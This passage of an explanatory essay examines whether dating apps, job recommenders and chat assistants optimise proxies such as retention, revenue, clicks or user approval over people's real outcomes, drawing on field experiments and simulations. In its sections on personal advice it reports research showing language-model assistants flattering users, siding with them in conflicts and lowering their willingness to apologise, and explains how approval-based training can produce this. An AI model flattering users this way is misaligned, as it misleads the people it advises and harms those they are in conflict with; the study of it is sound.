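The algorithm puts Yui first, although Ken is slightly more likely to match with Mei.

Finding the best order for a whole list would take far too long on a large service, so MRet scores each woman separately and sorts by score. This works well if each extra match adds less to a person's chance of staying than the one before. In a test with 20 users on each side, sorting this way did almost as well as trying every possible list.

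Kishimoto and colleagues then ran simulations with 1,000 users on each side. On artificial data, MRet retained more users than ranking by the chance of a match, though it produced only about 70 percent as many matches. It also did better than random lists and a fairness method that shows people in proportion to how likely others are to match with them. Random lists retained about as many users as ranking by the chance of a match, despite producing far fewer matches.

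A second simulation used real matches from the Japanese service and retention curves based on 60,000 records. Most pairs had almost no chance of matching, so random lists and the fairness method retained far fewer users. Ranking by the chance of a match did better, and MRet again retained the most. The researchers haven't reported a test on live users.

### Counting a couple as two lost users

Here, aiming for retention mostly helps users whom the service has neglected, although it sounds like a goal that would keep people single. Someone who gives up after a month without a match can't find a partner there. Many people would also consider it fair to move a match from Mei, who has ten, to Yui, who has none.

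A woman who met someone and deleted the app counts as lost, just like a woman who gave up. In the artificial data, more matches always make people more likely to stay, but in real login records, everyone who leaves because they met someone lowers the estimated benefit of a match.

For example, suppose one match would reduce a man's chance of giving up from 50 to 30 percent. Sho is only looking for fun and will stay unless he gives up, so the match raises his chance of staying by 20 percentage points. Ken wants to marry and has a 10 percent chance of leaving with the woman he matches with, so the match raises his chance of staying by only 10 points. With these estimates, the algorithm would score a match for Sho twice as high as one for Ken without anyone at the company intending it, even though Ken is the one who might find what he came for.

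The effect was probably small in the study because Kishimoto and colleagues sorted each sex into five groups and gave everyone in a group the same curve, and because few people meet a partner and quit within a month. A company that fitted a separate curve to each user and looked a year ahead would have more opportunity to favour people like Sho.

The curve may also overstate how much matches affect whether people stay. A man who opens the app every day in February will probably get more matches than a man who opens it twice, and he is also more likely to still be using it in March. The simulations assume that the matches themselves make people stay, so they can't test whether this is true.

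MRet gives both sexes equal weight. But Kishimoto and colleagues note that men are often the ones who pay for a dating service, so keeping them may matter more to the company. A company could easily count Ken's gain in the table more heavily than Yui's, in which case it would be choosing the women on his list more for his benefit than for theirs.

### Favouring popular users

Çeldir (2023), in *Essays on Contemporary Matching and Allocation Problems*, studied what happens when a dating service recommends popular people more often. The study, with Soo-Haeng Cho and Elina Hwang, used 15 months of records on 198,857 men and 39,939 women from a South Korean service. Each day the service showed every user two people, on cards with a photograph and a few facts. Users could open a card to see the full profile and then send a message, which the other person could accept or decline. The service earned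 money when users opened cards and sent messages, whether or not anyone accepted.

Users also rated each other's attractiveness from 1 to 5. Each additional point in a person's average rating was associated with 64 percent more recommendations, controlling for sex, age, region and several other characteristics. A system designed to produce matches might also favour people whom many users like, so this doesn't show that the company was trying to raise its revenue.

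To compare the two objectives, the researchers trained a model to predict who would open a card, send a message and accept one, then simulated 15 months of recommendations under three rules. The first recommended the people whose cards a user was most likely to open and answer with a message, the second recommended those most likely to lead to an accepted message, and the third recommended people at random.

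| | Revenue rule | Match rule | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Women recommended to men** | | | |
| Messages sent | 561,462 | 453,686 | 242,881 |
| Messages accepted | 81,295 | 111,845 | 35,887 |
| Share of recommendations that were popular women | 69% | 52% | 45% |
| **Men recommended to women** | | | |
| Messages sent | 99,870 | 97,799 | 36,089 |
| Messages accepted | 44,793 | 45,443 | 16,316 |
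| Share of recommendations that were popular men | 68% | 66% | 43% |

The objective hardly mattered when the service recommended men to women. When it recommended women to men, the revenue rule produced 24 percent more messages than the match rule but 27 percent fewer matches. Men like to write to popular women, who receive many messages and turn most of them down. In the real data, women with above-average ratings accepted 7.8 percent of messages, compared with 13 percent for other women.

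The published version of this research, *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms*, concludes that maximising revenue and maximising matches are "not necessarily at odds". That seems right for recommendations of men to women, but the loss of more than a quarter of men's matches shows a serious conflict between the two goals. Treating everyone equally would not resolve that conflict, because random recommendations produced the fewest matches.

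These are predictions based on how people behaved under the service's existing system, and they don't show which rule was closest to the one the company used. Çeldir and colleagues also expect a company's choice of rule to depend on its age. In their theoretical model, a service that can still grow moves towards the match rule because good results attract newcomers, while a mature service has less reason to.

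### Redesigns tested on live services

*Improving Match Rates in Dating Markets Through Assortment Optimization* (Rios, Saban and Zheng, 2022) describes work with an American dating company that had about 800,000 active users. The app showed most users three profiles a day and some as many as nine. The company's main objective was to maximise matches, but its algorithm leaned towards maximising likes. In the terms used earlier, this looks more like incompetence than misalignment, at least if the objective really was matches.

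The new algorithm used better estimates of whom each user would like, and accounted for whether that person would log in and like the user back. The researchers tried it in Houston for a week in August 2020 and left the old algorithm running in Austin and Dallas.

| | Matches in the week before | Matches during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Houston (new algorithm) | 704 | 890 |
| Austin | 901 | 836 |
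| Dallas | 1,113 | 1,168 |

Rios and colleagues estimate that the new algorithm raised matches in Houston by at least 27 percent, after allowing for the changes in the other two cities. A second test, in Austin, also favoured it. The improvement is more impressive because the company's rules let the algorithm choose only 38 percent of the profiles. Matches in Houston rose even though likes there fell by 9 percent.

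Almost all the matches came from showing users someone who had already liked them. Matches that began with a like in the same week rose from 267 to 436, which accounts for most of the increase. The algorithm was therefore not mainly using up a store of old likes, which would have made the improvement fade soon.

The algorithm also sometimes held back good candidates. Rios and colleagues found that each recent match lowers a user's chance of liking the next profile by at least 3 percent. If Ken has just had several matches, the algorithm may wait before showing him a woman who has already liked him. Saban explains in *Cupid's Code*, a Stanford article about the research (Gilbert 2022), that when a user is doing well, it may be better to take a really good option and "save it for a time when you're not as successful".

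Researchers have openly tested an algorithm that delays promising introductions, but they did it to produce more matches. Ken might still object, because the woman could meet someone else or leave the app before he sees her. The delay would still meet the algorithm's objective if it led to more matches across the whole service.

Chen, Hsieh and Lin (2023), in *Reducing Recommendation Inequality via Two-Sided Matching*, tested a different redesign on a Taiwanese service. Their system used each user's own likes to find suitable people instead of recommending the most attractive ones. They divided all the service's users between this system and two others, according to National Taiwan University's *Reducing Recommendation Inequality on Online Dating* (2023). The new system recommended a larger share of the women to at least one user and stopped recommending a few "superstars" to huge numbers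 of users. It also produced the most matches, "more than 1.2 times more" than the other systems, probably meaning at least 20 percent more.

Dividing users this way can bias the comparison because the three groups share the same pool of people. If the new system sends fewer men to Mei, she has more time for men in the other groups, and their results improve as well, so the comparison would understate the new system's benefit. It could also overstate the benefit if the new system's users took up the attention of women whom the other men wanted to meet.

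CoupLink's experiment, which ran from 13 to 26 January 2026, avoided most of this problem by changing the recommendations for a whole region. The new system aimed to limit each woman to 1.5 expected matches a day. The researchers found a clear improvement only after excluding the busiest 0.1 percent of cases. These cases had received 4.6 percent of all recommendations before the experiment. Once matched, the women in these cases exchanged messages with men about a third as often as other women did.

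Sekiya and colleagues report their main result in "effective dates", which are the discounted matches described earlier, not meetings that took place. With everyone included, effective dates rose by 0.002 per man per day, a change that could have been due to chance. Without the busiest cases, they rose by 0.003. The researchers had only one region with the new system to compare with the rest, so they call even their statistically significant results suggestive.

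These experiments are good evidence that some services could produce many more matches from the members they already have, but much weaker evidence that this would lead to more relationships.

### What Match Group and Hinge measure

Match Group told investors in early 2026 that two measures, Sparks and Sparks Coverage, are its most important early signs of progress at Tinder. Sparks is the number of users who have what the company calls a "six-way conversation", apparently an exchange of at least six messages. Sparks Coverage is the percentage of users who have one in a given period. The company considers Sparks a strong proxy for real connection.

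A conversation is better evidence of interest than a swipe or a match because both people have to keep replying. Engagement alone would be a poor guide, as a field experiment on a South Korean app illustrates. In the experiment, described in Fox School of Business' *The Secret To Making Matches in Two-Sided Markets* (2021), Jaehwuen Jung varied how many candidates users could view and choose. Giving men more choice increased engagement, but Jung found that more choice does not in itself lead to more matches.

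Sparks Coverage can also improve without anyone's experience improving. In Match Group's *Tinder Registrations Returned to Y/Y Growth in March*, the company reports that Sparks were 1 percent lower in March 2026 than a year earlier, while Sparks Coverage was 6 percent higher. Tinder had 7 percent fewer monthly users. Those figures fit together, because if the number of people having conversations falls by 1 percent and the number of users falls by 7 percent, the percentage having conversations rises by about 6 percent:

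0.99 / 0.93 ≈ 1.06

Slightly fewer people were having conversations than the year before. Tinder may have become better at matching the users who remained, or people who never had a conversation may have left.

Both measures can get worse, however, when users find a partner and leave. Suppose 20 of 100 users have a long conversation in March, and four of them form two couples and delete the app. If everyone else carries on as before, 16 of the remaining 96 users will have a long conversation in April, and Sparks Coverage will fall from 20 to 16.7 percent.

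Match Group mixes users' results with their activity when it describes these measures. *Tinder Sparks Coverage, a Core Engagement Metric for Conversations, Increased 4% Y/Y* calls Sparks Coverage an engagement metric in its headline, but its text presents the same increase as an improvement in "real-world outcomes". In the *MTCH Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), management says that Tinder's recovery starts with "user outcomes" and that the aim is to restore "durable user engagement".

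Match Group's next results, *Tinder Y/Y DAU and MAU Trends Improve as Turnaround Gains Momentum* (2026), describe both measures as broadly stable in the second quarter and present a smaller fall in Tinder's daily users, 4 percent over the year, as a sign of progress. Investors have good reason to care about that number, but it would also improve if fewer people left Tinder because they had found a partner.

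Since 2018, Hinge has asked users who exchanged phone numbers whether they met and whether they would like to see that type of person again. The answers can reveal bad dates that followed promising chats, which message counts can't. Hinge learns less about people who delete the app before answering, perhaps because the date went well, and a good first date may still not lead to a relationship.

Dating companies tell investors much more about conversations, users and revenue than about how many people found a lasting partner. A company can report one quantity to shareholders and train its software on another, so these reports don't show how the ranking works. Even so, managers have a reason to prevent a fall in Sparks, because they would have to explain it to investors that quarter.

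### What the lawsuits allege

On Valentine's Day 2024, a group of users filed a proposed class action against Match Group in a federal court in California. They claim that Tinder, Hinge and the company's other apps have addictive features that encourage "compulsive" use (Ortutay, 2024, *Dateless?*). They allege that these features "lock users into a perpetual pay-to-play loop" (complaint quoted in MLex, *Litigation alleging dating apps have addictive design (US)*).

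Match Group called the allegations "preposterous", according to Law360's *Oksayan et al v. MatchGroup, Inc* (2024). Top Class Actions reports that the company also argued that countless users had begun relationships through its apps and then deleted the apps. That is surely true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because an app can help millions of people find partners and still keep others swiping for longer than is good for them.

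The court hasn't decided who is right. Match Group pointed out that users had agreed when they signed up to have a private arbitrator, instead of a court, settle disputes. The users argued that this arbitration agreement was void, but in December 2024 a magistrate judge said the case should go to arbitration (Whitford, 2024, *Match Group addictive design lawsuit should be arbitrated, US judge says*). Clarkson Law Firm's *Dating app class-action must go to arbitration* (2024) adds that the court put the case on hold and that each user must now bring a claim individually.

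The allegations are mainly about how the apps encourage people to keep using them. A court could accept every allegation without finding that the apps hide suitable partners. Paid features and a constant supply of new profiles could keep Ken swiping until one in the morning even if the ranking were the best possible.

The US Federal Trade Commission sued Match Group in 2019, mostly over advertising and billing. One claim was that Match.com had advertised messages to non-paying members, who had to subscribe to read them, when it already suspected that the senders were fraudsters. A judge dismissed that claim in 2022, and Match Group settled the remaining ones for $14 million in August 2025. The dismissed claim came closest to the subject here, because it accused the company of making money from contacts that could never have led to a relationship. But it concerned deception about who had sent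 the messages, not how the service ranked genuine candidates.

### No public evidence of deliberate withholding

No public evidence shows that a dating service has deliberately withheld good partners to keep its users single and paying. The Korean simulations show that a service could increase its revenue in ways that reduce matches, but not that one has done so. Kishimoto and colleagues show that some researchers in the industry treat retention as the goal, but they propose to reach it by giving more matches to people who have few. The algorithm tested in Houston did hold some candidates back, but to produce more matches.

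The Houston test is also some evidence against the accusation. A company that wanted to keep its users unmatched would be unlikely to let outsiders try to increase its matches. After the test succeeded, the company began working with the researchers to use the algorithm in other cities.

This is reassuring about one company, but companies that let academics test and publish their results are probably not typical. A service that deliberately delayed good matches would have good reason to refuse such tests. Outsiders also can't see what a company has tried and rejected, or why. If an engineer found that a better ranking reduced subscriptions and a manager decided against it, users wouldn't notice, because their lists wouldn't change.

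Lawsuits can reveal such decisions by forcing a company to hand over internal documents. But the users' case against Match Group stopped before trial, and arbitration is usually private. Even if individual users pursue their claims and win, the public may never learn how the company chose its rankings.

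## The same delegation in job search and personal advice

Dating services lose the customers they satisfy. If this were their only problem, services without it should do much better, and we can test that in job search and personal advice. Many countries run a public employment service, which is free for job seekers and is meant to help them find work and leave. Millions of people now ask chat assistants about their partners and careers, and someone whose relationship improves can keep using the same assistant for everything else.

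### Who pays for a job recommendation

Commercial job boards usually let people search for free and charge employers, often for each listing or each click. Suppose a board earns $1 per click and shows two vacancies to 100 people each. Ten people click on the first, earning the board $10, but none gets the job. Four click on the second, earning it $4, and one is hired. An employer who keeps paying for clicks that don't lead to hires may eventually leave, which gives the board some reason to care about hiring, much as word of mouth does for a dating service.

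A public service doesn't have this conflict, but its software may still optimize for the same proxies. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) lists what recommenders learn to predict. According to papers from 2021 and 2022, Indeed's recommender predicted clicks and applications, LinkedIn's predicted applications and saved vacancies, and CareerBuilder's predicted applications. Sweden's public employment service tested a recommender that also learned from clicks. The service had employment records, but under the usual reading of European data protection law it couldn't use them in its daily operations.

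### What a public recommender achieved in Sweden

The Swedish test ran on Platsbanken, the country's largest job board, from April 2021 to March 2022 (Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot, 2023, *How can AI improve search and matching?*). The software found people who had clicked on the same vacancies and recommended to each what the others had viewed. The researchers randomly chose half of 1.9 million users to see these recommendations. They also randomly chose which of 605,000 vacancies could be recommended.

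For about 245,000 users who had registered as job seekers, they could link the experiment to official records of earnings.

| Outcome | Effect of seeing recommendations |
|---|---|
| Clicks on recommended vacancies | +44% |
| Clicks on all vacancies | +0.4% |
| Applications to recommended vacancies | +31% |
| Applications to all vacancies | No clear change |
| Share with any earnings afterwards | +0.4 percentage points, from 60.5% |

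Most of the extra clicks replaced clicks on other vacancies. A team that judged the system by clicks on its recommendations would have reported a 44 percent improvement, but the number of people in work rose by about 0.7 percent. The redesigned dating algorithm in Houston raised matches by at least 27 percent, but its effect on relationships could have been smaller by a similar proportion.

Still, four more people in work for every thousand is a useful result for software that costs little to run. In the 2023 paper, recommending a particular job had twice the effect on young, unemployed and less educated people. A later summary, *How can traditional AI improve search and matching?*, reports an overall rise in employment of 0.6 percent.

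These gains could have come from taking jobs that would otherwise have gone to other applicants. The researchers therefore kept some local job markets out of the experiment entirely and compared them with the rest. They found no significant drop in applicants for vacancies that the software didn't recommend. They also found no significant rise in hiring by the firms whose vacancies it did recommend, although the experiment may have been too weak to detect one.

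### Other public experiments

In *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment in France that tried to direct people to firms likely to hire them. It covered about 800,000 job seekers and 40,000 workplaces, and raised the rate at which people found short-term jobs by 1 percent. Applications to recommended firms were about 2.7 times as likely to succeed as applications to an average firm, but the overall effect was small because people sent only slightly more applications to the recommended firms.

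An earlier paper by the same team, *Encouraging and Directing Job Search*, studied about 1.2 million job seekers and found a 2 percent rise in job finding among women.

Smaller trials have also had mostly positive results. In *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, Belot, Kircher and Muller suggested alternative occupations to long-term unemployed people in Britain. More of them found stable jobs, but the effect was statistically significant only among those who had searched at least once. In a trial with over 1,250 people, Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari (2025) found that recommendations based on skills and those based on past experience both tended to help (*Helping Jobseekers with Recommendations Based on Skill Profiles or Past Experience*).

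A French website that combined search tips with suggested occupations and places was less successful. In *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?*, Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues evaluated it with 212,277 people and found modest effects on how participants searched for work. The Aix-Marseille School of Economics ran a column about the trial, titled *The sobering story of the website that attempted to bring unemployment down*.

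Removing the commercial motive therefore hasn't produced large gains in employment. None of these experiments compared a public service with a commercial one, so they can't show how much the motive harms job seekers. But they do suggest a rough limit on the harm from recommendations that are merely useless. If a recommender designed to help job seekers adds four jobs per thousand people, replacing it with a commercial one that gave useless recommendations would mean about four fewer jobs per thousand. A commercial board that steered people towards worse jobs could do more harm.

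The limit may not apply to dating. Swedish users who saw no recommendations could still search every vacancy on the site, so the experiment measured the value of adding a few suggestions. On a swiping app, the software chooses nearly everyone a user sees, so a bad ranking could do more damage.

### The likeliest job and the job people want

Even a public service has to decide what a good recommendation is. Suppose Ken is unemployed and the service knows of three vacancies. In the table, a job's value is how much better it would be for Ken than continuing to search, and each application takes effort worth 1 point. The numbers are invented.

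| Vacancy | Chance of getting it | Value to Ken | Expected gain from applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 20% | 10 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Office | 10% | 40 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Film studio | 1% | 90 | 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 |

The office is the best recommendation for Ken, but a service designed to get him hired as easily as possible would recommend the warehouse. A service that considered only his wishes would recommend the film studio, even though applying there isn't worth the effort.

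Bied and colleagues found that the two kinds of list differ greatly in practice. They worked with the French public employment service, which already scored how well vacancies fitted a person's stated criteria, such as occupation, skills, distance and pay. They built a similar score and compared it with the hiring score from a system trained on past hires. On average, the vacancy with the best hiring score ranked 2,027th by stated criteria, and the vacancy that best fitted those criteria ranked 4,403rd by hiring score.

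They then ran two experiments in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, in which each participant received ten recommendations. In March 2022, 18,947 people took part. For some of them, the software kept the half of the candidate vacancies with the best hiring scores and ordered these by the person's criteria. This group clicked on about 15 percent more vacancies than people whose list used only the criteria, and gave the vacancies the highest average ratings.

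The second experiment, in June 2023, had 30,973 participants. It tested a new system that predicted hires but also used stated criteria and data on which jobs people tend to apply for. The new system drew about twice as many applications as the list based on criteria alone.

Applications aren't a perfect guide to what helps people, because an application shows that someone expects to gain from it but not how much. Bied and colleagues derive a better measure. If *a* is the chance that a person applies after seeing a vacancy and *p* is the chance that an application succeeds, then, under their assumptions about how tastes vary, the value of showing it is proportional to

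*p* × −ln(1 − *a*)

A vacancy with *a* = 10 percent and *p* = 5 percent has the same 0.5 percent chance of leading to a hire as one with *a* = 50 percent and *p* = 1 percent. The formula gives 0.0053 for the first and 0.0069 for the second, because the person's stronger tendency to apply for the second job suggests that it would be worth more to them.

In the experiments, people applied to fewer than 1 in 100 recommended vacancies. When *a* is that small, the formula gives almost the same ranking as multiplying *a* by *p*. A service can therefore do well by ranking on this product, much like CoupLink's score, as long as it predicts both probabilities accurately. By this measure, the new system came close to the best possible list.

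That measure relies on the assumption that people apply when it is in their interest, which is another form of revealed preference. The experiments also produced too few hires to show which list gets more people into work, with only three in the first. The researchers estimate that even with the best system, a single recommendation had around a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a job.

### When everyone gets the same recommendation

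Usually only one person can fill a vacancy, even if it is ideal for a thousand. If a service sends 20 people to one suitable vacancy and nobody to another, it can fill only one job, but it can fill two by sending ten people to each. A dating service has the same problem when it puts Mei on too many men's lists.

The Swedish team dealt with crowding by removing any vacancy with more than 200 clicks in the previous 30 days, which excluded roughly the most popular 15 percent. This may not have hurt users much, since recommendations of less popular vacancies did more to get people hired. Bied and colleagues deliberately did not account for crowding in their rankings, so their results might not hold if a whole country used the system.

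Behaghel and colleagues went furthest, by choosing recommendations to maximise total employment. That is a reasonable aim for a government, but it isn't quite Ken's. The service might send him to his second-best firm because someone else has a better chance at the first. The gain in their experiment was in short-term contracts, which he may not have wanted. Public services, as with Singapore's matchmaking scheme, can have aims that differ from their users'.

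A service can also reduce crowding by giving people information. *Information About Congestion Redirects Job Search* reports several large experiments in which an online job platform showed job seekers how many others had applied for a vacancy. Applications to vacancies with few or no applicants rose by 0.9 to 6.4 percent. People could still apply for the popular vacancies, whereas users can't overrule a limit they don't know about. A dating service could hardly publish how many likes each member has, but it could tell Ken that a particular woman seldom replies.

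### Whether people follow an assistant's advice

When Ken asks a chat assistant whether to leave his job or his partner, he already knows his options. The assistant doesn't control whom he can meet or which vacancies he can see, but it can still have real authority over the decision if he usually does what it recommends.

The best evidence on this comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The study recruited 2,302 people in Britain. Most talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A randomly chosen control group talked with it about hobbies.

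Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem reported following the assistant's advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the control group. People weren't noticeably more cautious when the stakes were higher, and more than 60 percent said they had followed the advice even when it was hard to reverse or had serious consequences. Giving the assistant personal information about the user raised the share who reported following its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 percent.

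The advice had no measurable lasting benefit compared with talking about hobbies. Well-being was slightly lower right after people discussed a problem, perhaps because they had just been thinking about it, but the two groups were about equal at the follow-up. Anxiety or depression got clearly worse for similar shares of both groups. People who followed the advice felt better than people who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Motivated people may be more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better.

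This doesn't show that AI advice is useless. Most participants brought fairly minor problems and had only one conversation, and three weeks is too soon to judge a decision to leave a partner. Luettgau and colleagues also compared two kinds of chat, so any benefit of conversation itself would have helped both groups. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) instead compared chatting with an AI to writing in a journal, and found that people felt better after chatting.

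People followed the assistant's advice at a high rate without getting any better off, and they hardly adjusted their reliance to the stakes. This is more of a concern than harmful advice, since only about 1 in 1,000 of the assistant's messages was potentially harmful, and a filter replaced those before participants saw them.

### Assistants that take the user's side

Suppose Ken and Mei are now a couple. They quarrel after he cancels a trip without asking her, and he asks an AI assistant whether he was wrong. He would probably like to hear that he wasn't. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for an assistant's excessive agreement or flattery.

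Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others judge who was at fault. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not describe current assistants.

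The researchers then measured how this affects people. In two experiments with 1,605 participants, people imagined themselves in a conflict where the forum had blamed them, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o.

| Experiment | Belief that they were right, after support instead of criticism | Willingness to apologise or make amends |
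|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first study | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, second study | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

In the second study, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. This made no significant difference to either result, so labelling the advice as AI-written probably wouldn't protect people.

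The live chat is the most realistic test but also the hardest to interpret. The researchers instructed one version of the assistant to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. There was no neutral version, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Nobody knew who had been at fault, either, so some people may have been right not to apologise. The experiment shows the assistant's stance changes people's judgement of their own conflicts, and the earlier tests show which stance commercial models tended to take.

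People also preferred the assistant that agreed with them. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants in the live chat rated its answers 9 percent higher for quality and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. Participants called the flattering assistant fair or objective about as often as the critical one.

### How training on approval creates a bias

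An assistant can become flattering even if its developers only want to help users. A common method of training works roughly like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request.
2. People rate the answers or pick the one they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model to predict these judgements.
4. They adjust the assistant so that its answers get higher predicted scores.

The objective is then approval, which is a proxy for how much the answer helps. People give their approval immediately, before they know how the advice turned out.

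Suppose a more flattering answer pleases Ken by 1 point but harms him by 3 points over the following months, because he and Mei stay angry for longer. If he foresees only a fifth of the harm when he rates the answer, his rating changes by

1 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.4

Training on his ratings would therefore make the assistant more flattering, even though each flattering answer harms him. If he rated the answer a month later, when he could see four-fifths of the harm, the change would be 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.4, and training would make the assistant less flattering. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the timing of a request for a rating can reverse what a system learns.

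This can happen even if nobody wants Ken to keep paying. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues shows the same mistake, where a platform that wants to make users happy misreads what they choose in the moment. Gausen (2025), of the AI Security Institute, raises a similar concern in the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*. In long-running studies of AI companionship, people sought more of it while enjoying it less, so a company that judged success by the number of conversations would have thought it was doing well.

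Commercial motives can make the mistake harder to correct, because a company that reduces flattery may lose users to one that doesn't. But companies also have some reason to reduce it, since an update to GPT-4o drew a public backlash for being too sycophantic. When the study by Cheng and colleagues appeared in March 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy, according to Fortune (2026). Stanford News reports that the researchers could make models less sycophantic, and that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical.

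Advertising could add another conflict. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT with some American users and said the ads wouldn't influence its answers. Anthropic said the following month that Claude would remain free of ads. Keeping ads separate from answers prevents the most obvious abuse, such as recommending a divorce lawyer who paid for the mention. But a company that sells ads still earns more when people talk to its assistant for longer. None of the advice experiments described here tested an assistant with ads.

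### What carries over from dating

| | Dating service | Job service | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually pays | Users and advertisers | Employers or the state | Subscribers, sometimes advertisers |
| Does success end the user's need for it? | Often | Often | Rarely |
| Can researchers observe the result? | Rarely | Yes, through employment records | Rarely |
| Does someone else have to agree? | Yes | Yes | No |
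| Can popular options become crowded? | Yes | Yes | No |

Poor proxies are also a problem in job search and personal advice. Sweden's public employment service used clicks as a proxy even though it had nothing to sell, and developers can produce a flattering assistant by trying to satisfy its users. Changing who pays for a dating service would therefore not be enough to make it serve its users well if it still relied on a poor proxy.

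Dating services are unusual in that the people who pay often leave when the service succeeds. This conflict of interest applies less to job search and personal advice. A commercial job board can lose a visitor who finds work, but the employer who paid for the vacancy is pleased and may come back. An assistant needn't lose a user when its advice works.

Job services also have much better evidence about results than dating services do. A hire has a date and an employer, and tax or benefit records may show whether it lasted, so researchers can train a recommender on real outcomes. *Designing labor market recommender systems* reports that an early French system ranked the job a person later got among its top 100 recommendations 57 percent of the time. Official records don't show whether couples are happy, and no dating service has published a comparable result for lasting relationships.

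Personal advice can also affect someone who isn't using the service. On a dating app, Mei can at least decline to match with Ken, but when he asks an assistant about their quarrel, it has only his account. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the flattering assistant was also less likely than the critical one to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

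## What a service aligned with its users would have to do

A dating service could serve its users much better without predicting compatibility any better. It would have to find out what each user wants and how things turned out for them, and base its rankings on the answers. It would also have to look after the people it recommends and admit how little it can predict. Several services already do parts of this, but none has published evidence of doing all of it.

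### Asking what each user wants

Ken wants to marry, while Sho is only looking for fun. A ranking with one objective for everyone will fail at least one of them, so the service should ask each user what they are looking for and judge its success by that aim. For Ken, success could be a relationship that he and his partner both still endorse a year later. For Sho, it could be dates that he and the women he met both enjoyed. The service would mostly introduce people whose aims fit together, so that Ken doesn't spend months meeting women who only want fun.

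People don't always know or admit what they want, and some work it out as they go along. *Compass* (2026) tested a tool that lets people describe in words what they want in a social media feed. Participants mostly wrote their preferences in response to a post or to something in their lives, and they made 73 of 92 refinements directly in the feed. A dating service should therefore ask users again what they want after a few dates. If Ken says he wants a wife but keeps choosing women who don't want to marry, the service can ask him about it instead of treating his clicks as his real aim.

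Giving people what they ask for doesn't guarantee that they benefit. In the *Compass* test, the feeds followed users' written wishes more closely than the comparison feeds did. Users also rated their time as better spent, but that increase could have been due to chance.

### Following up after people leave

In VentureBeat's *Hinge now wants to know how your date went*, Hinge's founder, Justin McLeod, called it "kind of crazy" that dating apps could follow people only as far as a match. Hinge asks about first dates and now also surveys people who aren't currently using the app.

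To find out whether it had helped, a service would survey a random sample of former users at fixed times, such as three months, one year and three years after they left. It would ask whether they have a partner, whether they met that person through the service, and whether they are glad they used it. Fixing the times prevents the company from asking couples only when they are happiest. A random sample also includes people who gave up, whom eHarmony's studies of married couples left out.

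Many former users won't answer a survey, and those who do may be happier than those who don't. Suppose 1,000 people leave in a month, 400 of them with a partner. If half of those 400 answer but only a fifth of the others do, the company gets 320 answers, 200 of them from people with a partner. It would report a success rate of 62.5 percent when the true rate is 40 percent.

A common correction is to weight the answers. If men over 40 answer half as often as everyone else, each of their answers counts twice. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues weighted surveys of social media users this way by age, region, activity and time on the platform. But weighting corrects only for differences the company can see, and someone who left with a partner may look just like someone who gave up.

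The company would do better to pick 100 of the 680 silent people at random and try much harder to reach them, by telephone or with a payment. If all of them answered, about 29 would have a partner. Applying that share to everyone who was silent brings the estimate back to 40 percent. Some people will never answer, so the company should also publish the range of possible results. With only the 320 answers, the true rate could be from 20 to 88 percent.

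Former users may reasonably object to a dating company tracking their love lives, especially since an email asking whether they are still with their partner also advertises the service. The company could ask permission when people leave and have an independent organisation run the follow-up survey. The survey needs only a sample, so most former users would not have to be contacted.

### Learning from results that arrive late

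A service that waited a year to judge every change to its ranking would improve very slowly. It can instead use a surrogate measure, an early sign that stands in for a late result. The usual method has four steps:

1. Take people who joined more than a year ago and record early signs, such as long conversations and second dates.
2. Fit a formula that predicts the one-year result from those signs.
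3. Try a new ranking on some users for a few weeks and put their early signs into the formula.
4. Keep the new ranking if it predicts a better one-year result.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) pools what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities knew about such measures. Most thought that a change that helps in the short run seldom does harm in the long run. *PROXIMA* (2026) reports that at Netflix, predictions from the first 14 days of 200 experiments agreed with the results after 63 days 95 percent of the time. Decisions to launch a change held up 79 percent of the time.

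Several of the exceptions involve quality. When Facebook began sending only relevant notifications, people spent less time on it at first but more after a year. When it turned off some of its protections against clickbait and similar content for a random group, that group was more active after a month but less active after two years. These long-run results are still measures of use. On a dating service, where success makes people leave, early activity could easily be misleading.

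A surrogate also has to cause the late result, or at least carry the ranking's effect on it. If sociable people have more second dates and more relationships, an extra second date may not make a shy person more likely to find a relationship. Sigerson and colleagues therefore prefer formulas learned from experiments to those learned from ordinary records. They also describe "metric gaming". A team might notice that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, and then send everyone a notification every 7 days. That raises activity at day 7, but it also means that activity at day 7 no longer reliably predicts activity at day 60.

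### When second dates become the target

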